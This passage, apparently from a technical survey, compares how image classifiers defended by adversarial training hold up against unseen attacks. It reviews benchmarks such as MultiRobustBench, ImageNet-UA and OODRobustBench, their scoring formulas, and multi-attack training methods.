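| L1, L2 and L∞ training with learned noise and extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 | Below the top three | 16 of 181 |
| L2 training with a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 | Below the top three | 5 of 181 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ training with learned noise | 81.45% | 63.54 | Below the top three | 16 of 181 |
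| LPIPS training with a penalty on varying outputs | 72.47% | Below the top three | 3.30 | 21 of 181 |
| LPIPS training | 71.58% | Below the top three | 3.04 | 21 of 181 |
| Ordinary training with penalties based on random noise | 72.14% | Below the top three | 2.47 | 1 of 181 |

The three defences with the best worst-case scores have the lowest accuracy on unaltered images of all 16.

Dai and colleagues conclude that every model does worse than random guessing in the worst case. A reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a worst CR of 3.30 means that some attack reduces the model's accuracy to 3.3% or less, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

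A useless model could also top this ranking. A program that labelled every picture "cat" would be right on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, and no attack could change its answers. Its worst CR would be at least 10, three times the best score on the leaderboard. The gaps between 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47 therefore deserve little weight. The order of the models also depends on the formula. When Dai and colleagues instead divided each model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, the same three models took the top three places in reverse order.

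#### Strong settings and spatial attacks

Each worst CR comes from a single setting, which can change the average by only about half a point. The gap between 67.76 and 3.30 could therefore come from a defence that fails against almost every attack above some strength, or from one that fails in only one setting.

The test's L∞ changes go up to about 0.1 on the 0–1 pixel scale, more than three times the usual radius, and its L2 changes go up to 2.5, five times the usual radius. The defence with the best average was trained at the usual L∞ and L2 radii and at an L1 radius of 7.8, and 45 of the 60 Lp settings in the test are stronger than the radii used in its training. Participants in the study by Sharif and colleagues mislabelled many images altered by an L∞ distance of 0.1, so some of the errors counted at the strongest settings may be on images that people would also mislabel.

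Dai and colleagues do not report which setting produced each worst-case score, so the share due to strength alone is unknown. Their website can plot a defence's accuracy against the strength of each attack. Recomputing the worst CR with a lower maximum strength would show how much strength contributes.

The evidence on spatial attacks is better. No defence has a CR above 38.48 on Elastic, averaged over its 20 strengths, and the best result on StAdv is 50.35. Neither result belongs to a model in the top three by average CR. Given those limits, the leading model must average at least 74 on the remaining settings to reach 67.76 overall, so these two attacks lower its average by more than six points.

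They also seem to matter for the worst case. Dai and colleagues trained a separate group of ResNet-18 networks on LPIPS attacks and tracked them over 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The average CR generally rose, but the worst CR fell. Split by attack type, the worst CR generally rose for every attack except Elastic. Adding Elastic attacks at a strength of 0.7 to the training made little difference to these trends.

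Extra training data also raised the average CR of LPIPS-trained networks but left their worst CR about the same, again because of Elastic. One such ResNet-18 reached an average CR of 69.14, which Dai and colleagues call the best result so far. But they tested these networks with weaker Lp attacks than the leaderboard uses, and they warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

The two leading models by worst CR were also trained on LPIPS attacks, so Elastic may well determine their scores too, though this is inferred from similar models. Attack strength and type can also act together. For example, a strong warp may produce the lowest ratio, below that of either a weak warp or strong noise.

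### The stability constant

A defence may do well against the attacks its developer trained on and then collapse when an attacker switches to something only slightly harder. The stability constant measures the steepest such drop:

$$L_{\alpha}(f)=\max_{\substack{P_1\in K_{\text{learner}},\;P_2\in K\\ 0<|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|\le\alpha}}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(f,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(f,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

K_learner contains the settings covered in training, and K contains all the test settings. The difficulty s(P) is the error rate of the ResNet-18 networks trained on P. Dai and colleagues compare only settings whose difficulties are within α = 3 percentage points of each other. If a classifier is 70% accurate under a familiar L2 attack and 30% accurate under a warp that is one point more difficult, that pair gives a value of 40, and lower constants are better.

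The published constants are far larger, for example 4,947 for the model with the best worst CR. That model gets 72.47% of unaltered images right, so no two of its accuracies can differ by more than 72.47 points. A constant of 4,947 therefore requires two settings that differ in difficulty by less than 0.015 points, or between one and two images in a test set of 10,000. Retraining the reference networks would probably change their error rates by much more than that, so the constant can depend heavily on which two attacks happen to be almost tied in difficulty. Dai and colleagues found that narrowing α to one point left nearly all the constants unchanged, as one would expect if near-ties determine them.

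The constant also depends on how many attacks the defender trained on. The model with ordinary training has a constant of only 1.75, because it trains only on unaltered images and few attacks are close to these in difficulty. When α is one point, its constant is 0. Because of this dependence, the MultiRobustBench website recommends comparing constants only between defences with the same training threat model.

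Within such a group, the constant may still help. Among the four L2-trained models, it ranges from 457.71 to 1,110.00, and the model trained with a million synthetic images has the lowest. The two LPIPS-trained models have constants of 4,947 and 5,823, and the one with the lower constant was trained with an added penalty meant to reduce such drops. A graph of accuracy against difficulty would show the same drops without the result depending on one near-tie.

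### Newer scores from 2025 and 2026

As of December 2025, MultiRobustBench still covered only CIFAR-10. The number of evaluations required is an obstacle to scaling it up, since the original results took 2,880. More recent studies have developed other ways to weight attacks and their strengths.

#### Weights for a stated scenario

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested training methods on 21 attacks, 17 of them from the ImageNet-UA collection. On CIFAR-10, they represented attackers who can edit pixels precisely by giving each of three Lp attacks a weight of 6 and each of the other 18 a weight of 1. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, they gave the extra weight to snow, fog and blur, with self-driving cars in mind.

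Readers can test other weights if the chosen ones are published along with the reason for them. Two of the methods, PCGrad and the researchers' own CAS, compare as follows on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Mean under Lp attacks | Mean under the other 18 | Published weights | Equal weights on all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | 53.78% | 50.36% | 52.07% | 50.85% |
| CAS | 52.91% | 50.67% | 51.79% | 50.99% |

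The published weights give the three Lp attacks half the total. Equal weights would give them a seventh, and CAS would then lead by 0.14 points. Neither lead means much, since the published averages have standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.35 points over five runs. Still, the example shows that whether a method ranks first can depend on a scenario the researchers imagined rather than measured. These scores also don't measure robustness to unforeseen attacks, because the methods were trained on all 21 attacks.

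#### Scores over the whole range of strengths

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) presents a score that does not require choosing one strength for each attack. Its attacks look for the smallest change to each image that fools the model, which produces a complete curve of accuracy against strength.

The curves often cross, so the ranking of defences depends on the attack radius. Among 20 CIFAR-10 defences ranked under AutoAttack at a range of L2 radii, 17 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places across L∞ radii.

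The Defense Optimality Index divides the area under a model's curve by the area under a "defense frontier". For each image, the frontier uses the largest change that any model in the pool withstood. Each area equals the average size of the smallest successful change. If that average is 3 units for a model and 5 units for the frontier, the index is 60%.

Scionis and colleagues rank the models separately in L0, L1, L2 and L∞. The last column here is a plain average of the four indices, a measure they do not use.

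| CIFAR-10 model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in L∞, trained in L∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| Leader in L1, trained in L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 | 65.6 |

The L∞ leader would come ninth of 20 by this average, and the L1 leader would come first despite being sixteenth in L∞. The choice between attack types therefore matters as much after averaging over strengths as it did before.

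The index still depends on a choice of strengths. It gives equal weight to every strength up to the point where the last image on the frontier fails, and some changes of that size may alter what people see. It also depends on the pool, because a strong new defence would raise the frontier and lower the index of every other defence. Scionis and colleagues deal with this by publishing a fixed pool. So far they use only Lp attacks, though they say the method could include patches and other changes.

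### What to publish with a score

A good report lets readers replace its weights with their own. For a defence that claims robustness to several attackers, it would include the following:

- **Accuracy on unaltered images and under each attack, at several strengths.** The report should also identify which attacks the developers used for training or tuning. MultiRobustBench lists the share of its settings that each defence saw in training, which makes it easier to separate preparation from generalisation.
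- **The weights and the reason for choosing them.** Developers should fix the weights before they see the results. Equal weights are acceptable as a convention if the report calls them that. When two defences are close, the report should also give the weight at which their order changes, such as the one sixth for JPEG in the DINOv2 comparison.
- **The mean, the worst attack and the union.** The worst attack should appear by name, because "8.1% under Kaleidoscope" is much more useful to a developer than "8.1% in the worst case".
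- **The result for each image.** Only these results allow readers to compute the union for a different list of attacks. A compact way to publish them is to record, for every image and attack type, the smallest strength that fooled the classifier. For nine attack types and 10,000 images, that is 90,000 numbers.
- **The search behind each accuracy.** Cinà and colleagues maintain a public ranking of Lp attacks, and citing an attack's place on it helps readers judge the accuracy. Developers who use warps or overlays need to provide their own evidence that the search was strong enough.

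Testers should choose attack strengths with particular care when they measure accuracy against the union of attacks. If the union included all 180 attacks in MultiRobustBench, no defence could score above 3.3%, and the scores would hardly distinguish one defence from another. The union should include only strengths that leave the images recognisable to people and that the simulated attackers would plausibly use.

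Some papers already follow part of this advice. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports accuracy on unaltered images, under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks separately, and under their union. On CIFAR-100, its model is 28.40% accurate under the L1 attack but 18.23% under the union, so it misclassifies more than a third of the images it gets right under L1 when they are attacked with L2 or L∞.

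## Measuring how far Lp training carries over to unseen attacks

Adversarial training in an Lp ball is the most common defence, and developers know how well it works inside that ball. The two versions of ImageNet-UA and a later study of 706 models measured how much of that protection extends to warps, snow and colour changes.

### The effect of a larger L∞ radius

In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 models on ImageNet-100, using eight attacks at a range of strengths. For each training image, they picked a random wrong class and a random strength between 0 and the maximum ε, then ran a ten-step attack towards that class (30 steps for Elastic). They tested the models with 200-step attacks.

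The table gives results for L∞ and L2 training with a ResNet-50. The last column, mUAR, averages the scores on six other attacks. A score of 100 on an attack means the network does as well as one trained on that attack. All radii are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Unaltered images | Score, L∞ attack | Score, L2 attack | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
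| L∞, radius 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, radius 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, radius 300 | 85.9% | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| L2, radius 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, radius 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
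| L2, radius 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| L∞ 8 and L2 2,400 jointly | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
| L∞ 16 and L2 4,800 jointly | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Up to an L∞ radius of 4, the L∞ score and mUAR rise together. Between 4 and 32, the L∞ score rises from 72.1 to 88.1, with a peak at 16, while mUAR falls from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who chose the radius by the L∞ score would pick 16, where mUAR is 4.8 points lower and accuracy on unaltered images is 9.4 points lower than at a radius of 4.

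Kang and colleagues conclude that training at large radii fits the network to L∞ changes at the expense of other attacks. Lower accuracy on unaltered images could also reduce mUAR, but it cannot be the main cause, because the L2-trained network at radius 4,800 has an mUAR of 50.5 despite being less accurate on unaltered images than any L∞-trained network.

The L2 score of the L∞-trained networks also falls, from 73.6 to 41.9 over the same range of radii, so a developer could have detected the narrow fit to L∞ attacks with an ordinary L2 test. Training at too large a radius loses much of the gain in mUAR, but even the network trained at radius 32 has more than twice the mUAR of the undefended one.

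### L2 training compared with L∞ training

The best L2-trained network in the 2019 study has an mUAR of 50.7, 8.4 points above the best L∞-trained one. Kang and colleagues report large improvements on every held-out attack except Fog, even on Elastic, Gabor and Snow, which look nothing like L2 noise. Networks trained on a particular attack still do much better against it, all scoring above 80 and often above 90.

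L2 training has no clear advantage over L∞ training at small radii. Interpolating between the L2 networks trained at radii 600 and 1,200 gives an mUAR of about 42.3 at 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images, the same as L∞ training at radius 4. Unlike L∞ training, L2 training keeps improving mUAR at larger radii, reaching 50.7 as accuracy on unaltered images drops another seven points.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks on both norms together. At each step, they ran both attacks and trained on whichever image had the higher loss. This took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. The jointly trained networks closely match the L2-trained ones in every column, which suggests that the L2 attack supplied most of the training images.

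Training on other pairs of attacks worked less well than training on a single attack. A network trained only on Elastic at strength 8 scored 91 against Elastic, but one trained on both Elastic and L∞ scored 43. Training only on L1 gave a score of 87 against L1, while adding L∞ at the same L1 radius gave 62.

#### The 2023 results by attack

Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using UA2, the mean accuracy under eight non-Lp attacks. L∞ training at 8/255 raised a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0%, and L2 training at radius 5 (on the 0–1 scale) raised it to 13.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 21.6 and 20.0 points respectively.

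The table gives the separate accuracies, along with two larger networks. The bottom row is the mean of the seven attacks other than JPEG.

| | ResNet-50, undefended | ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | ResNet-50, L2 5 | ConvNeXt-base, L∞ 4/255 | ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 87.3% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 23.8% | 39.1% |
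| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 47.9% | 34.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 16.1% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 30.2% | 4.0% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 12.8% | 23.1% |
| UA2 | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| Mean without JPEG | 1.8% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

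L2 and L∞ training both improve the ResNet-50 on all eight attacks, although the gains on Kaleidoscope and Gabor are tiny. L2 training's lead over L∞ training comes entirely from JPEG, and without it the L∞-trained network is very slightly ahead. JPEG is the core attack closest to ordinary added noise, so these results only weakly support Kaufmann and colleagues' recommendation of L2 training as the stronger baseline. Such attacks may also explain part of L2 training's lead in the 2019 results, since two of the six attacks in mUAR are JPEG and L1.

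L2 and L∞ training again perform equally at small radii. A ResNet-50 trained with L2 at radius 1 and one trained with L∞ at radius 2/255 both have 69.1% accuracy on unaltered images and a UA2 of 6.4%.

On smaller datasets, L2 training mostly gives a higher total score (UA2) than L∞ training, but lower accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet-100, the L2-trained network has a UA2 of 25.0% and the L∞-trained one 17.5%, while their accuracies on unaltered images are 71.6% and 79.7%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding UA2 scores are 45.8% and 41.5%, and the accuracies on unaltered images are 82.3% and 86.1%.

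Another CIFAR-10 comparison in the same paper gives the opposite result, with 21.4% for L2 training and 39.8% for L∞. However, this L2 network probably had much weaker adversarial training than its stated radius of 2 suggests. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 95.5%, almost the same as the undefended network's 95.8%, even though its stated radius is twice that of the network that scored 45.8%.

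### High UA2 without Lp robustness

ConvNeXt-V2-large was not adversarially trained and has 0.0% accuracy under PGD in the L∞ ball at 4/255, but its UA2 of 19.2% is well above that of either adversarially trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues use such models to argue that Lp robustness is not necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks.

The example shows that a network can score well on UA2 and still be defenceless against L∞ attacks. It does not show that Lp training is a poor way to raise UA2, because the ConvNeXt also has a newer architecture and much more pretraining than the ResNet-50. A better comparison is between networks of the same design. An undefended first-generation ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters, the size of ConvNeXt-base, has a UA2 of 9.7% and classifies 83.8% of unaltered images correctly. The L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base has a UA2 of 22.3% and classifies 76.1%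 correctly. Training more than doubled UA2 and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.7 points, though the two networks may also differ in other details of their training.

The ResNet-50 had a worse tradeoff at the same radius of 4/255, gaining 6.3 points of UA2 but losing 12.2 points of accuracy on unaltered images. The drop of about 20 points at larger radii is therefore partly due to using an old network.

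The undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large beats the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base on five of the eight attacks and loses on JPEG, Wood and Snow. Without JPEG, it would lead overall, 21.9% to 20.0%. Its figures may be too high, however, because they come from the same fixed-step PGD that overstated DINOv2's accuracy in the L∞ ball.

### Training on generated images

More training data raises accuracy under Lp attacks, so it might also help against unseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on 50 million similar images from a diffusion model, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

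| Training data | Training attack | Unaltered images | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 86.1% | 41.5% |
| 50 million generated images | L∞, 4/255 | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| 50 million generated images | L2, 0.5 | 95.2% | 51.2% |

The networks trained with generated data score 5.4 to 10 points higher on UA2 and are also more accurate on unaltered images. But their training radii are half as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A smaller radius usually raises accuracy on unaltered images by itself, so some of that gain is not due to the data.

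The smaller radius probably didn't cause the rise in UA2. In another set of CIFAR-10 networks from the same paper, L∞ training without extra data gave a UA2 of 37.3% at 4/255 and 41.4% at 8/255. If the same holds here, the smaller radius lowered UA2 by about four points in the L∞ case, and the generated images raised it by more than ten. This correction is rough because the other set used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. L2 training's advantage also disappears with generated data, but these four networks aren't enough to tell whether the data or the radii removed it.

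### Seen and unseen robustness across 706 models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested many more models, 706 in total. They took 187 from earlier work and trained the rest. All but 15 had Lp training at one of the usual radii. The relevant part of the benchmark here is a set of six attacks that differ from the training attack. The benchmark also measures robustness on photographs from other datasets and on corrupted images.

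Two of the six attacks are Lp attacks, one with a larger radius than in training and one in the other norm. For CIFAR-10 models trained at L∞ 8/255, for example, OODRobustBench uses L∞ 12/255 and L2 0.5. The other four are StAdv, which warps the image; ReColor, which changes its colours; and PPGD and LPA, which limit the LPIPS distance from the original image. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, 2020) proposed that limit because networks robust to one narrow set of perturbations, or to a union of several, remained vulnerable to imperceptible changes outside it.

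The drop below is the average difference between a model's accuracy under its training attack and its mean accuracy under the six others.

| Training | Models | Average drop | Leading model, training attack | Same model, six unseen attacks | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 396 | 18 points | 70.7% | 35.8% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 239 | 42 points | 85.0% | 36.7% | 35% |
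| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 56 | 22 points | 59.8% | 29.9% | 52% |

The leading model in each group loses about half its accuracy or more. How much it loses depends partly on the attack strengths chosen. L2-trained CIFAR-10 models face an L2 attack at twice their training radius and an L∞ ball whose corners lie at more than three times that radius. Their 42-point drop is therefore not evidence that L2 training generalises worse than L∞ training.

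Including two Lp attacks in the average also hides how badly some models do on the other four attacks. One L∞-trained ResNet-18 has 49.4% accuracy under its training attack. It averages 45.5% under the two unseen Lp attacks but only 19.1% under the other four, for an overall mean of 27.9%.

#### Which attacks an Lp score predicts

Li and colleagues fitted a line to predict accuracy under each unseen attack from accuracy under the training attack. They report R², the share of the variation in unseen-attack accuracy that the line explains. R² is above 0.7 in every group for the unseen Lp attacks, and accuracy under ReColor also follows accuracy under the training attack well. The fit is poor for PPGD, LPA and StAdv, and R² is close to zero for LPA and StAdv on L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models.

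An R² near zero means that, among models that already have Lp training, the ones with better Lp scores are no better against that attack. The training itself may still give some protection. Li and colleagues also tested two defences that were designed for random corruptions and had almost no accuracy under Lp attacks. Both scored 0.0% on the four non-Lp attacks, where the L∞-trained ResNet-18 scored 19.1%.

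The correlations also depend on which models are in the pool. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker CIFAR-10 models, the L∞ score correlated less strongly with robustness to ReColor and to attacks in the other norm. In the L2 group, most correlations became stronger, because the researchers' own models and the published ones followed different linear trends.

For the mean of all six attacks, their published figures for L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models imply the line

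$$\text{unseen accuracy}\approx 4.8\%+0.47\times\text{accuracy under the training attack}.$$

On average, a 10-point gain in accuracy under the training attack comes with a 4.7-point gain under the unseen attacks. Adding training data while keeping the training radius fixed gives close to the same ratio. Extra synthetic images raised one Wide ResNet's accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% under its training attack and from 29.4% to 33.7% under the unseen attacks. With extra real images, the accuracies were 66.0% and 34.0%, respectively.

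Larger networks do worse against unseen attacks than the line predicts. Increasing a Wide ResNet from 36 million to 415 million parameters added 3.9 points under the training attack but only 0.3 under the unseen ones. Scaling up a model to rank higher on an Lp leaderboard may therefore barely improve its robustness to other attacks.

#### The predicted ceiling

Li and colleagues extended each line to a hypothetical model with 100% accuracy under its training attack, which gives the ceilings of 52%, 35% and 52% in the table. They conclude that further improving Lp robustness with existing methods is unlikely to produce high robustness to unseen attacks.

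The general conclusion is reasonable, but models can exceed the ceilings. The leading L2-trained model, with 85.0% accuracy under its training attack, already scores 36.7% on the unseen attacks, above its group's ceiling of 35%. The lines also extend far beyond the data, since no L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model in the study exceeds 71% accuracy under its training attack. They also fit the results for some of the underlying attacks badly.

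Some models also do much better on unseen attacks than the trend line predicts. One has 53.8% accuracy under its L∞ training attack and 46.2% on the unseen attacks, where the trend predicts about 30%. It ranks 70th in its group by accuracy under the training attack, but third when the ranking includes the benchmark's other tests. Its training method changes how the network compares features with classes, so a different method can apparently raise accuracy on unseen attacks above the trend without a better Lp score.

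Such outliers need a second check. Li and colleagues compared MM5, their fast Lp attack, with AutoAttack and found an average gap of only 0.16 points. For the four non-Lp attacks, they reused settings from earlier studies. A model could score unusually high because those attacks fail to find adversarial examples that exist.

### When an Lp score is a useful guide

Kaufmann and colleagues found that Lp robustness correlates with UA2 among adversarially trained models, whereas Li and colleagues found that it correlates poorly with robustness to most non-Lp attacks. The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things.

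Moderate adversarial training helps against nearly every attack in these studies. When comparing a model trained this way with one that had no adversarial training, a much higher Lp score therefore suggests better robustness to unseen attacks. Li and colleagues mostly compared models that were already adversarially trained at the same radius. Those models' Lp scores differed because of data, size and training details, whose benefits carry over only partly. Because each group has one training radius, their study also could not detect the decline that Kang and colleagues found at large L∞ radii.

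The choice of attacks matters as much as the choice of models. A score that includes JPEG, L1 or ReColor will follow Lp robustness more closely than one based on warps and polygons. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), for example, trains in the L∞ ball and uses L2 and L1 attacks to measure generalisation to unseen threats. This is a fairly easy test, because Li and colleagues' results show that an L∞ score predicts robustness to other Lp attacks better than to other kinds of unseen attack.

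On OODRobustBench, that project's largest ConvNeXt scores higher than its ViT-base under the L∞ training attack (57.8% to 54.9%) but slightly lower on the six unseen attacks (28.0% to 29.0%). The L∞ score is therefore a poor reason for choosing between them.

### Newer vision models

Recent work has broadened the range of models more than the range of attacks used to test defences. The review *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) finds that research on adversarial training, detection and certification still concentrates on Lp attacks such as PGD. It recommends also evaluating models on physical attacks, spatial distortions and realistic corruptions.

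*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares how often several classes of attack succeed against 36 vision models, whose training sets range from 1.2 million to about 22 billion images. It groups the models by supervised, self-supervised and contrastive training, so it is better suited to studying the effect of data than that of Lp training.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* covers adversarially trained models, adding 17 robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench to its four main models. Its conclusion, stated in the title, is about agreement with human categories, not accuracy under unseen attacks. The 2023 comparison of Lp-trained and undefended networks on the ImageNet-UA attacks predates many of the vision models now in use, but neither study replaces it.

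## Training a classifier for attacks it has not seen

A developer who wants more protection than Lp training gives can train on several attacks, train on a broader perturbation set, start from a better network, clean images before classifying them, or update the classifier when a new attack appears. Each has raised at least one robustness score. They differ in computing time, accuracy on unaltered images, and how hard researchers have tried to break the resulting classifiers.

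### Training on several known attacks

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to n attacks with two losses. Write Aₖ(x) for the image that attack k makes from x:

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L\big(\theta,A_k(x),y\big),\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\max_k L\big(\theta,A_k(x),y\big)$$

The average loss trains on all n altered images, and the max loss trains only on the most damaging one. They correspond to mean accuracy and union accuracy, respectively. Both require running every attack on every training image, so the computation grows in proportion to n.

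Laidlaw and colleagues compared these losses on CIFAR-10, using L∞ noise, L2 noise, the StAdv warp and the ReColor colour attack. They also tried picking one attack at random for each update.

| Training | Unaltered images | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 only | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
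| All four, random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| All four, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| All four, max loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

Training with the average loss gives slightly higher mean accuracy over the four attacks (41.2%, against 40.0% for the max loss), but the max loss gives higher union accuracy. Neither matches the specialised networks on L∞ or L2 noise. Tramèr and Boneh likewise found that networks trained to resist several attacks usually have error rates 5 to 10 points higher than networks trained on each attack separately.

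Their MNIST experiment went much worse. A network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks seemed to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. The network had learned to mask its gradients for L1 and L2 changes, so the training attacks stopped finding adversarial examples. Anyone who trains on several attacks therefore needs to include a gradient-free attack in the final test.

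### Why one kind of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that L∞ and L1 robustness are mutually exclusive in a simple two-class problem. The class y is +1 or −1. One strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small. The L∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, and the L1 attacker may make changes whose absolute values add up to at most 2.

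Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sum of the weak features has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attacker who moves each feature by 0.06 shifts the mean to −300y, and the sign is then right 0.1% of the time. The L1 attacker can move the sum by only 2, but can reverse the strong feature.

No cleverer rule helps. If the true class is +1 and the L∞ attacker shifts the weak features, the attacked input has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. If the true class is −1 and the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature, the attacked input has exactly the same distribution. A classifier cannot distinguish these cases, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the error rates against the two attackers add up to at least 100%.

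Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. If the spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. Photographs are far more complicated than this problem, and the measured losses on them are much smaller than the theorems allow. Still, the proofs show that training on more attacks does not guarantee robustness to all of them.

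*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) describes a related conflict between pixel noise and recolouring. For small changes, the damage from noise depends on the size of the whole loss gradient, while the damage from recolouring depends only on the part that points along colour changes. Resisting recolouring means removing that part. If the network uses colour to tell classes apart, the rest of the gradient must grow to compensate. For example, under the L2 norm, if the useful direction has length 1 and only 0.8 of it lies outside the colour directions, the gradient must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large, and noise does 25% more damage.

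Their CIFAR-100 results fit this account. The table shows accuracy under APGD in the L∞ ball and under ACE, a recolouring attack.

| Defence | L∞ (APGD) | Recolouring (ACE) |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP, which balances several Lp norms | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| Meta Noise Generation | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

RAMP does as well under L∞ noise as a network trained on that attack alone, but fails almost completely under recolouring. TaFD is designed to avoid this conflict by using separate parts of the network for different groups of attacks. It groups known attacks by frequency pattern, predicts which group an incoming image belongs to, and sends the image to the part trained for that group. This gives the best balance of the three, but an attack from an unfamiliar group could be sent to the wrong part.

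### Cheaper training on many attacks

Multi steepest descent, a method by Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, merges several Lp attacks into one. At each step it compares the moves each norm allows and takes the one that raises the loss most. Lp attacks are easy to merge this way because they all change the same pixel values. A warp and a colour shift are harder to merge because they have different hidden variables.

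#### Meta Noise Generation

In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) save time by sampling one attack for each update. A second network, the noise generator, takes the image and random numbers and produces a noisy copy, which the method projects into the same Lp ball as the attack. The classifier's loss combines the usual loss on the attacked image with a penalty for differences between the predictions for the unaltered, attacked and noisy versions.

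Kaufmann and colleagues tested this method, MNG for short, on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. MNG trains on Lp attacks, so none of the eight test attacks appeared in its training. They report that UA2 rose from 21.4% for "the best Lp baseline" to 51.1%. But their table includes an L∞-trained network with a UA2 of 39.8%, so the gain is 11.3 points, not 29.7. The 21.4% comes from the L2-trained network whose high accuracy on unaltered images suggests that it had very little effective adversarial training.

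Another of their L2-trained networks scores 45.8%, which would reduce MNG's lead to 5.3 points. Ordinary Lp training with 50 million generated images gives 51.2% or 51.5%, depending on the norm, and both networks are also more accurate than MNG on unaltered images. A team that can generate more training data may therefore not need MNG.

#### Scheduling attacks with a bandit

Wang and colleagues fine-tune an adversarially trained network for ten epochs on 21 attacks. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. CAS gives an attack a high reward if training on it has recently lowered the loss under that attack quickly, and if losses under other attacks fell too. It adds a bonus for attacks it has rarely used, so that it keeps trying them.

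The table gives weighted mean accuracy over the 21 attacks on CIFAR-10. Times are averages over three datasets.

| Fine-tuning method | Mean accuracy under attack | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.51% | – |
| Random attack at each update | 51.41% | 2,387 s |
| Fixed order | 51.23% | 2,375 s |
| Average over all attacks | 51.46% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients | 52.07% | 47,824 s |
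| CAS | 51.79% | 2,408 s |

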